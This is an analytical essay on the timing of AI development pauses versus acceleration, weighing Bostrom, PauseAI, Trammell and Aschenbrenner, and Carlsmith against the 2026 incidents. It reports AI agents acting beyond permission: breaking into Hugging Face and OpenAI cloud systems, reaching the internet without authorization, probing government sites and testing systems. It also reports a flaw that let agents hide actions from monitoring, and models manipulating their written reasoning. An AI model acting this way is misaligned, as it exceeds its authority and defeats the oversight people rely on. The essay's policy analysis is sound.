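Much of the reasoning comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Nobody knows whether such a technology is possible, and people could not uninvent it after discovering it.

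Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make from ordinary materials. Almost everyone would have refrained from making one, but a few people among billions would not have, and that would have been enough to destroy many cities. People might never have invented a way to protect the remaining cities.

Nick Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that someone would use a weapon of mass destruction. A "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, would raise the risk, and further gains in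 capability would not lower it again.

Bostrom thinks a general halt to technological development would be so difficult and costly that it would itself be a catastrophe. He prefers to slow particular dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Permanently preventing the invention of a technology that by default destroys civilization would also take much of the policing and international cooperation that would help people survive its invention, so a halt could give people time to build those institutions but not replace them.

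AI models become impossible to recall only after copies spread. In *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), a security executive told Axios that leading developers can put filters in front of dangerous capabilities, but that copies of open-weight models people have already downloaded will never have those filters. A developer can still shut down a model that no one else holds. OpenAI (2026) deactivated one of its research prototypes, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access after the prototype helped break into another company in July 2026.

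Irreversibility is therefore a reason to keep a capability from spreading, but advocates of an early halt also need a reason why nobody should create it. The July break-in is one, because the prototype did its damage during an internal test, and OpenAI had never planned to release it.

### Two proposals

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for a treaty that would bring nearly all advanced AI chips under international monitoring. They suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. The limit is so low because nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous. They would also outlaw publishing research on more powerful AI methods, and they want governments to be willing to destroy an illegal data center by force.

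Some advocates of a halt mainly fear that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, whoever built it. They would therefore want a halt even if AI never helped attackers more than defenders.

The campaign group PauseAI answers objections to its proposal in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* The proposal would pause work on general models that have more than a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), use more than 10^25 calculations in training, or look likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The pause would have no fixed length.

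GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and models that anyone can download surpassed it long ago. A halt at GPT-4's level, where PauseAI drew its line, would once have come before almost every danger. By late 2026 governments could only stop further progress, and whether that would still come early enough depends on which capabilities they fear.

PauseAI answers the objection that a pause might come too early by arguing that the chance of catastrophe is already high enough to justify one. It cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice that people facing an uncertain deadline should act as if it were the earliest possible one. That advice works well when people lose little by acting early, as when a student who doesn't know whether an exam is on Tuesday or Friday prepares for Tuesday. The losses from a halt grow the longer it lasts, so its advocates also have to show that the extra years of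 halting are worth those losses.

PauseAI has a better argument, which is that protests, lobbying and negotiation could take many years to produce a treaty. A government that wants to be able to halt in 2030 therefore has to start before then. This is a strong case for negotiating early, but the halt itself could come later.

### Dangers that a halt leaves in place

An early halt does nothing about nuclear war, natural pandemics or bioweapons made without AI. Ord's rough estimates in *The Precipice* put the risk of existential catastrophe from everything except AI at about 9 percent over the next century, or a little under 0.1 percent a year. In the worked example, a five-year pause stops being worthwhile only when the background hazard exceeds about 0.86 percent a year. By Ord's estimates, other dangers are therefore a weak objection to a halt of a few years. Over a 50-year halt, the risk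 from them would add up to more than 4 percent, some of which advanced AI might have prevented.

A long halt could also become permanent. PauseAI acknowledges Bostrom's worry that fear could make all AI development taboo, and proposes to avoid this by stating in advance when work should resume. It would let work resume once provably safe AI can be built, but that may never be possible.

That condition is also poorly suited to the offense-favored window. Researchers could learn how to build AI that reliably obeys its makers while schools still lacked air filters and hospitals still ran old computers. Development would then resume with the window still ahead and just as dangerous. A halt meant to protect people from attackers also needs a condition about defenses, such as how many people have good respirators or how quickly companies install security fixes.

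Governments would also have to keep tightening the limits, because training needs fewer chips as algorithms improve. If they improved as fast as image-recognition algorithms once did, eight chips could do the work of 64 after 27 months. Both proposals therefore cover research on algorithms, though PauseAI admits that software is harder to trace than hardware.

An early halt also gives up any defenses that need better AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls the need to build defensive systems the strongest argument he sees for quickly training much smarter models, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). But he also hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common and doubts that any company can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer.

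Advocates of a halt can reply that if it works, attackers don't get better AI either, so many of the missing defenses would have protected people only from attacks that the halt prevents. This argument works well for new kinds of cyberattack. It is weaker for natural pandemics, which will come anyway, and it fails if someone secretly breaks the agreement. PauseAI would also let regulators approve some training runs and would exempt most narrow models, such as those for medical diagnosis, so some defensive work could continue.

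### When a pause looks needless

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked developers, in an open letter, to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies carried on. If they had stopped for six months, they would have resumed in September 2023, more than two and a half years before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Critics could have called the pause an expensive false alarm, and anyone who asked for another would have found it harder to win support.

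PauseAI wants a pause to last until there is broad agreement on how to develop frontier AI safely, rather than expire after six months. It also argues that waiting makes a pause harder to get, because people come to think it is impossible and companies with more money at stake spend more on lobbying against it. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured which is larger.

A related problem with an open-ended halt is that people would see no disaster whether the halt had worked or the danger had never been real. Governments would have to keep the halt in place for years without a visible threat, while voters heard about the medicines and income they were giving up.

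PauseAI expects politicians to compromise, and it accepts that a national pause or a badly enforced international one could be worse than no pause. It defends a treaty backed by inspections, sanctions and, in extreme cases, military action, which is the version least likely to pass before the danger is obvious.

### The warnings before July 2026

An early halt requires a warning before the dangerous capability arrives. Cyberattacks provide a test case, because OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

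Outsiders had reason to think such an attack was possible. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists several independent tests in which frontier models had found unknown flaws and taken over realistic networks. AISI had even described a model that tried to get into the testing system when given an impossible exercise.

But these tests measured models that developers had already trained. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the earlier trend. Someone who chose a halt date by extrapolating from older models would probably have chosen one too late.

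OpenAI also had internal warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the company's technical report. About two months before the break-in became public, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board. A monitoring tool flagged related activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. The agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

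In August Brockman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its models' cyber capabilities in the real world. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that he had told journalists in July that models are now good at so many things that it is hard to keep track of any one. At the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among other teams. The Next Web notes that this doesn't prove a connection, but also that OpenAI hasn't said who now approves the assessments.

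Tests of a model's behavior have also missed serious problems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and AISI reported a fourth on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic later said its audits before release had given no warning of misbehavior this serious.

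### What a capability threshold triggers

Developers try to make warnings systematic by defining capability thresholds in advance and tying each one to a response. OpenAI's rules have a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

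OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, below its Critical threshold, yet Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The unreleased prototype carried out most of the break-in, and Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target. Even so, Sol contributed to the kind of harm that the Critical threshold is meant to prevent.

OpenAI said on 7 August that, based on tests from the previous few days, it could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, Astra. The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security rules (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

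By then Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did well on that too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

The rating led to stronger safeguards, and release followed within days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features first, followed by defenders in a program called Daybreak Blue. For other users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. Other filters back up the model's refusals. The threshold thus set conditions for using a capability that already existed, but an early halt would need one that stopped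 work before the capability appeared.

A lower threshold might have served that purpose. OpenAI released its first model with a High cyber rating in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and five before the break-in. If every developer had agreed to stop at that level, they might have avoided much of what followed.

Applied to biology, the same rule would have stopped development much sooner. OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold for biology in June 2025. The later laboratory trial, though small, found no sign that models from about that time helped novices, so a halt in mid-2025 would have looked needless to many people. A halt then would also have left Mozilla without the model that helped fix hundreds of Firefox bugs.

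Companies can also change their own rules. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It still paused some work later that year, so a company can pause without such a pledge, but outsiders can't count on it to do so.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped some work in 2026, mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describe most of the stops in this table.

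| Company | What stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Resumed in stages from soon after the July break-in | Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The break-in; OpenAI also cites early evidence about Astra |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
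| OpenAI | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | From 7 August until each project complied | Possible Critical rating |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Not stated | Three incidents disclosed in July |
| Anthropic | Riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | The same |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | Agents' unauthorized activity in September |

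Accounts differ on what triggered OpenAI's September pause in training. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects the pause to agents probing government websites, while The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

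Each of these stops followed an incident or a finding that a model might have crossed a threshold, so none was an early halt. Each company acted alone, so its rivals could keep training, and the stops with a stated length lasted days or weeks. The companies mainly wanted to contain their own models, and they didn't wait for hospitals or software makers to prepare.

The pauses are still evidence against the idea that companies under commercial pressure will never stop. They also produced some security work. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its systems, and the agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

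The eleven-day pause was too short to deal with every weakness. On 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. On 1 December, two months after training resumed, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest cyber range.

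### Where a halt could still be early

It is probably too late to halt development before the window opens for cyberattacks. Frontier models can already find and exploit unknown flaws, open-weight models are months behind them, and criminals have begun to use AI tools. Governments can still stop further progress, but the window would already be open, and the outcome would depend on how quickly defenders used the time.

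The argument for halting development before the window opens is strongest for the worst biological capabilities. There is no public evidence that an AI model can guide someone to a pathogen capable of killing a large share of humanity, so this window may not have opened yet. A defense might also never catch up with such a pathogen, which brings it closer to what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

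A timely warning is also less likely, because nobody can safely test a model by having it make a dangerous virus. The July break-in alerted the whole industry, and the damage was some compromised servers and stolen data, but an equivalent accident with a pathogen could itself be the catastrophe that a warning is meant to prevent.

A biological halt might therefore have to rely on a fixed limit that doesn't require measuring the danger, such as a cap on training computation. But such a cap could miss a specialized model trained on viral genomes. PauseAI says nearly all narrow models fall outside its restrictions because they are small, and a viral genome model could be small too. PauseAI's separate condition about abilities might cover it, but the group concedes that a model's abilities are hard to predict before training.

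Governments could instead restrict specialized biological models and keep the most dangerous biological data out of general ones. Cyber defenders would still get better AI, and the restriction would be closer to Bostrom's advice to slow particular technologies. This approach would work only if models' biological skill depended mainly on that data. But Mythos Preview became good at hacking without special training, and if models can become skilled with pathogens the same way, only a halt to general frontier development would prevent that.

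## Should development speed up to shorten the window?

For cyberattacks, the window is probably already open, so it is too late to pause before it opens. One alternative is to speed up development to shorten the window, because the danger from attackers accumulates for as long as it lasts. The best-known version of this argument is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 working paper on economic growth, which he later reworked with the economist Philip Trammell. The forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* quotes his conclusion that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

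Their model covers technology as a whole, and only part of it carries over to attackers who use AI.

### Why richer societies buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the yearly hazard as:

h = c × T^a × x^b

T is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety, and x is the share they do consume. They give up the rest by paying for protections such as pandemic monitoring or by banning profitable but risky production methods. The constant c sets the overall scale, a measures how fast danger grows with technology, and b measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it.

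In the paper's illustration, a is 1 and b is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything, the hazard doubles. If technology doubles and people keep their old level of consumption, x halves. The doubled technology multiplies the hazard by two and the halved x divides it by four, so the hazard falls by half. As long as b is larger than a, growth can reduce the hazard without making anyone poorer. If b is no larger than a, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, which would itself destroy civilization.

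People who can afford safety may still not buy it. In the model, a planner chooses x by weighing a little more consumption now against a slightly better chance of having a future. Growth shifts this choice toward safety because, as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and the future matters more. In the illustration, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by almost two-thirds.

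At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises in step with technology. Once the last dollar of consumption is worth less than the reduction in risk it could buy, the planner gives up a growing share. In the long run, consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year instead of the 2 percent that technology would allow, because the rest goes to safety. If the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, it peaks at a little under 0.2 percent in about 25 years and then declines, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely.

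The risk of catastrophe has to decline fast enough for its total over time to stay finite. In this model, that happens only if doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by more than half. Otherwise the planner never gives up enough consumption for safety, and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

### How speed lowers the total

Doubling the speed of development halves the time spent at each level of technology, and so halves the risk from any range of levels. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that faster growth can raise the risk per year while reducing the number of years at risk.

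A planner who expects faster growth also has more to lose, and so spends more on safety before the growth arrives. But the gains can be small. In the simulation, an immediate ten-year jump ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

In the model, a higher peak makes hurrying past it more valuable, because each day near it is more dangerous. A commenter on the forum post suspects that the argument for hurrying fails if the peak is high enough. The commenter would be right if people could stay below the peak, if waiting would lower it, or if hurrying would raise it.

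### What the result rests on

Supporters of faster AI development have used the model, for example in the newsletter post *AI acceleration*. But the model's wealth effect is slow. In the simulation, the hazard's long-run rate of decline after the peak is only 0.4 percent a year. At 2 percent annual growth, people would be only about 6 percent richer by the end of a three-year window. AI might make growth much faster, but people would still have to turn the money into working protections within months. The case for crossing the offense-favored window quickly therefore has to rest on spending less time at each level, and it needs some reason other than wealth for the danger to fall.

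The argument's reliance on a planner is another weakness. On a forum thread about the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objects that countries may build dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a failure to coordinate could stop the decline in risk, and that the result describes an economy in which humans are still in charge. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion. They also warn against using it to oppose regulation, since growth makes people safer in their model largely by bringing severe regulation sooner.

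Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft includes a less hopeful case. In the draft, the outcome depends on how risk changes when consumption and safety spending grow in the same proportion. If risk falls, people become safe without any special effort. If risk rises moderately, it can peak and then decline. If risk rises steeply and new safety ideas quickly become harder to find, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable, and the speed of development could then change only when it happens.

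### Building AI to defend against AI

Defensive AI could reduce the danger even if wealth did not. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, considers it the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. In *An Alien Mind*, he says he wants such models to secure infrastructure, stop rogue AI agents in real time and invent new protections.

In the same passage, Pachocki warns that this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and he calls racing ahead at all costs absurd. He wants developers to train stronger models only as fast as their confidence in safety allows, under mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He also describes a narrow window for securing critical systems with the best models available now, which is an argument for using existing models quickly. So he supports continuing development, but under limits.

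Kahn calls the argument circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. That seems too harsh, since a defender may need a better model to counter one that somebody else already has. But if every company reasons this way, each new defensive model adds to the threats everyone must defend against once its capabilities spread.

Londoño (2026) makes a similar case in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argues that attackers don't need the best model, because a well-staffed group can make up for a weaker model with more labor, while defenders need frontier models to stay ahead. A pause, in his view, would let attackers catch up. His example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which exposed a kind of attack that the companies had not thought possible.

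This is a good argument against a pause that binds only the leading companies, but a weaker one for speeding up. Suppose attackers trail the frontier by six months and the frontier starts moving twice as fast. If attackers still need six months to copy each model, defenders have the same time as before, and their models are further ahead of the attackers' models, which is the advantage Londoño wants. But defenders also have to prepare for twice as much new capability in that time. If attackers also learn to copy twice as fast, defenders get only three months.

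### Less time to patch, build and legislate

Many protections take months or years to put in place, however good the models are. In an extreme example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, danger grows with technology, while protections improve on a fixed schedule that divides the hazard by roughly the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows more slowly than in proportion to elapsed time, the total risk is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows faster, the total risk is infinite and a catastrophe is certain.

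The effect can be much milder in a short window. In the earlier example, with its three-year window, doubling the speed cuts exposure from 3.0 points to 1.5. If defenses also reduce the hazard at 50 percent a year from the day the window opens, exposure is 1.5 points at the normal pace and 1.0 at double speed. Doubling the speed then helps less than a third as much, and it stops helping only if defenses remove more than about 69 percent of the hazard in the first year.

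An advocate of speed can therefore admit that defenses take time and still want to hurry. But these figures assume that stronger AI ends the window by itself. Suppose instead that the window ends only when hospitals have replaced old machines and software makers have changed how they deliver fixes, and that faster AI development doesn't speed up that work. At double speed, the hazard peaks after nine months instead of eighteen. It stays at its peak for nine months, until defenders start to catch up, then falls over the next eighteen months as it would have anyway. Exposure rises from 3.0 points to 3.75.

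The advocate's best answer is that AI could also speed up some of the slow work. That might end the window sooner for a company that writes and updates its own software, but it would do less for a hospital with old equipment and very little for a legislature.

### A riskier transition

Faster development also leaves less time before developers build AI that they may be unable to control. In the worked example, a small increase in transition risk, from 10 percent to about 11.3 percent, is enough to cancel the benefit of doubling the speed.

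*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* describes one way this could happen. In its model, companies divide scarce resources between reaching artificial general intelligence first and making it safe. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of the pool into speed, and disaster becomes more likely. If the market is large enough, they race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off.

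An advocate can reply that faster development doesn't require spending less on safety, because a company or a government could spend more on both. Safety methods have also improved along with capability. Pachocki points to training on human feedback, which was central to the first AI assistants, and to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Such monitoring became possible only once models could reason in writing. He says GPT-6 Astra is much better aligned with human intentions than GPT-5.6 Sol.

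But Pachocki also reports that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. If developers sped up now, they would do so while losing one of their main ways to check what their models intend.

### When the speed itself is dangerous

How fast capabilities change may also affect the hazard directly, in addition to affecting how long the danger lasts or how much safety work gets done. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides give the example of building an AI whose impact is immediate but unknown in advance. Their paper models this by multiplying the hazard by the speed of development raised to some power, here called z. The exposure from a given stretch of the curve then varies with speed^(z − 1).

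The table shows the resulting exposure, in points, for the window in the worked example.

| z | Half speed | Normal pace | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

When z is 0, risk depends only on the level of capability, and speeding up reduces it the most. When z is 1, each advance carries a fixed risk, so speed doesn't change the total. When z is above 1, several advances are more dangerous together than one after another, so going slower is safer.

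Nobody has measured z for AI, but it could exceed 1 when progress is very fast. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes, says that ordinary delays used to leave a gap between models, which gave researchers time to find out what the new model could do and companies time to strengthen their systems. He thinks progress has already begun to outrun people's ability to adapt. He expects that once AI does all the work of AI research, advances that recently took three to six months will come at least once a day. At that pace, testers could not finish with one model before the next replaced it.

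An advocate of acceleration can answer that people take more care when the danger is greater. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once the planner is already spending on safety, this extra care can make acceleration reduce the total risk even when z is somewhat above 1. They admit that their formula exaggerates the effect, because it assumes that one precaution can cover many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works that way, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Testing AI models is more like the equipment, since each new model needs its own tests.

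Their December 2025 revision reaches a compromise, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). If running several experiments at once is riskier than running them one after another, faster growth increases transition risk, which limits how fast growth can safely be. The safest rate is still above zero as long as the existing state of the world carries any risk, and according to the abstract it "may easily be high".

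The safest speed may be lower than the current pace. In the worked example, a transition risk of 10 percent is equivalent to about 10.5 points of exposure, compared with 3 from the window. If doubling the speed halves the window's exposure but doubles the transition's, the safest speed is about half the normal pace. That speed gives an 89.4 percent chance of success, compared with 87.3 percent at the normal pace and 79.8 percent at double speed. If the window were five times as dangerous, the safest speed would be about 1.2 times the normal pace.

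### The case for pacing

In July 2026, employees of the leading US AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,300 people signed. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The letter is mainly about AI systems that do the research behind the next AI systems. It asks for the ability to slow that work, not for anyone to stop now.

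Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, says the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than today's. They may therefore disagree with the advocates of speed less about the current pace than about what happens if AI research is automated.

The letter mentions developing security measures as one use for the extra time. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and signed it, finds that part vague. He would use the time for independent audits, better ways to understand what happens inside models, and preparation for biological attacks. He would also use powerful AI for safety research, so he wants slower development partly to use AI for defense.

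Fist and Khan take this further in their response to the letter. If pacing becomes necessary, they would identify the riskiest kinds of automated research and encourage companies to move staff and chips from that research to cyberdefense, biodefense and safeguards. Defensive work could then speed up while frontier research slows. They think early access to new models may keep defenders ahead in cybersecurity, but they expect staying ahead to be much harder in biology, where faster progress would leave defenders even less time.

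Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reports that he proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. These steps concern oversight and coordination rather than particular defenses. Companies that followed them could still train stronger models for defenders, though defenders might get each one later.

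Pachocki, Amodei, and Fist and Khan all allow for AI-built defenses, so the need for such defenses doesn't determine how fast development should go. The right speed depends on whether companies would protect more people by using another month of computing power to train the next model or to fix known weaknesses with the current one. Fixing weaknesses looks better for existing software, because tens of thousands of flaws were found in 2026 and few have been fixed. Training the next model could be better for problems that current models can't solve, such as writing complex programs without exploitable flaws.

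### When a fast crossing wins

Speeding up makes most sense for someone who thinks attackers are a much greater danger than the transition to superintelligence. The transition must also remain almost as safe as it would be at a slower pace, which is more plausible with a modest acceleration than with fully automated research.

For speeding up to work, stronger models must also be what ends the danger. Defenders must get them before attackers do and be able to act on what they find. A browser maker that can update most of its users within days comes fairly close to this, but most hospitals and water utilities don't. In biology, if protection depends mainly on factories and air filters, faster AI progress would bring forward the dangerous capabilities more than the defenses.

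Finally, the acceleration has to last until the window closes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a period of faster growth followed by slower growth can increase total risk, because the world may spend longer at a more dangerous level. Suppose developers in the worked example cross the first half of the window at double speed, cause a serious accident at the peak, and have to stop for two years before continuing at the normal pace. Exposure comes to 6.25 points, more than twice what it would have been at the normal pace throughout. The accidents of 2026 led to pauses of days or weeks, but a deadlier one could lead governments to impose a much longer stop.

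## Should a pause wait until defenses have matured?

A late pause did no better than an early one in the worked example, so anyone who recommends waiting has to explain what a late pause would let people do that an early one wouldn't. Bostrom says researchers could study the system they plan to launch. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks AI could do much of the safety work for them.

Both arguments are mainly about AI that escapes human control. People also need protection from attackers who use AI, and a pause timed well for keeping AI under control may come at a bad time for defending against these attackers.

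### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting standard. He leaves future generations for another paper. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die without some great medical advance.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise that average to about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, that chance would have to be below 33 percent.

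Those limits come from comparing launching now with never launching. To find the best launch date, Bostrom divides the time before launch into the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and a deliberate pause between having AGI and deploying it widely. He expects safety work to speed up sharply at the start of the pause. Until then, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over to AGI. Once AGI exists, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails while raising its capabilities slowly, and use it to help with safety work. He expects progress to slow later in the pause because researchers will try the most promising ideas first.

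In Bostrom's scenarios, transition risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause, 25 percent a year for the next 12 months, 5 or 10 percent a year for the following five years, and 2 percent a year after that. He chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

The table gives the best pause length in two of his eight scenarios. In the columns with more deaths, the yearly death rate rises from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20 once AGI exists.

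| Risk from a launch today | AGI exists now | AGI exists now, more deaths | AGI in five years | AGI in five years, more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 3.6 months | No pause |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 9.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 5.0 years | 1.3 years |

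The figures 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur because safety work slows at those points, which makes them natural times to stop waiting. The conclusion that a short pause is best therefore depends heavily on how long Bostrom assumed the burst of faster safety work would last.

He also works out the best launch date if people could choose when AGI arrives. If AGI is five years away and a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk, the best plan is to bring AGI forward to today, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. If AGI is ten years away, the best launch date is 8.7 years before its normal arrival. Hurrying makes sense in these cases because the months after AGI arrives are much more productive for safety than the years before it. At an 80 percent risk with AGI five years away, hurrying no longer helps, and the best launch date is 2.2 years after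 AGI's normal arrival.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

### What his pause does for defenders

In Bostrom's model, the pause begins once AGI exists, whether or not society's defenses are ready. The model has no variable for those defenses, so it can't show whether AI will still favor attackers at that point. Bostrom mentions that systems close to AGI could spread the ability to make bioweapons, enable swarms of armed drones or help start a major war. He thinks a sudden change in death rates around that time would more likely be a rise than a fall, and he treats this as a reason to keep the pause short. He also lists longer exposure to the dangers of existing AI as one way a pause could backfire.

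Bostrom's pause is also closer to a delayed release than to a pause in frontier development. The delay could help defenders if the developer used the system during those months to find and fix flaws in other people's software, but his calculation includes only work on the system's own safety.

The window makes less difference by Bostrom's standard than by one that considers humanity's whole future. On Bostrom's figures, a person alive today already has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. The window's peak hazard in the worked example, 2 percent a year, would raise that to 4.5 percent. The other standard counts only catastrophes, so the same addition would raise the background hazard 21-fold, from 0.1 to 2.1 percent a year. By Binder's rule, if transition risk shrinks at 10 percent a year, the window would raise the acceptable risk at launch from 20 to 31 percent by Bostrom's standard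 and from 1 to 17 percent by the other.

Bostrom's burst of safety progress changes one result of the worked example, in which even a short pause at the peak of the window did harm because transition risk shrank by only 10 percent a year. The next table uses his faster rates during the burst and 5 percent a year afterward, and keeps the example's other numbers. It assumes that defenses don't improve during the pause.

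| Length of pause | Transition risk afterward | Chance of success, pause after the window | Chance of success, pause at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 3.6 months | 7.0% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| 1.3 years | 5.2% | 91.9% | 89.6% |
| 5 years | 4.3% | 92.4% | 84.0% |

If safety work really speeds up this much, a pause of a few months is worthwhile even when the risk of attack is highest. The best length for a pause at that point is about half a year. Once defenses have matured, a pause can continue for years, because each extra year adds so little risk from attackers. Mature defenses are therefore most valuable to someone who thinks the safety work will take a long time.

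### A level where AI can help but can't take over

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems. In the other, they help people make AI safe, judge how risky it is and hold development back when necessary. Disaster becomes likely if the first loop runs much faster than the second.

Carlsmith suggests that a natural place to hold AI capability is a range he calls the "sweet spot". AI systems in this range can radically improve safety if people can get useful work out of them, but they have no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Pausing earlier means relying mostly on human researchers, who are few and slow, while pausing later means working with systems that could take over if they chose to.

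He doesn't claim to have proved that people should save their restraint for this range. The argument assumes that they can slow AI development only so much in total. He points out that earlier efforts could instead make later ones easier, because governments would have practiced working together and set up a system for inspections.

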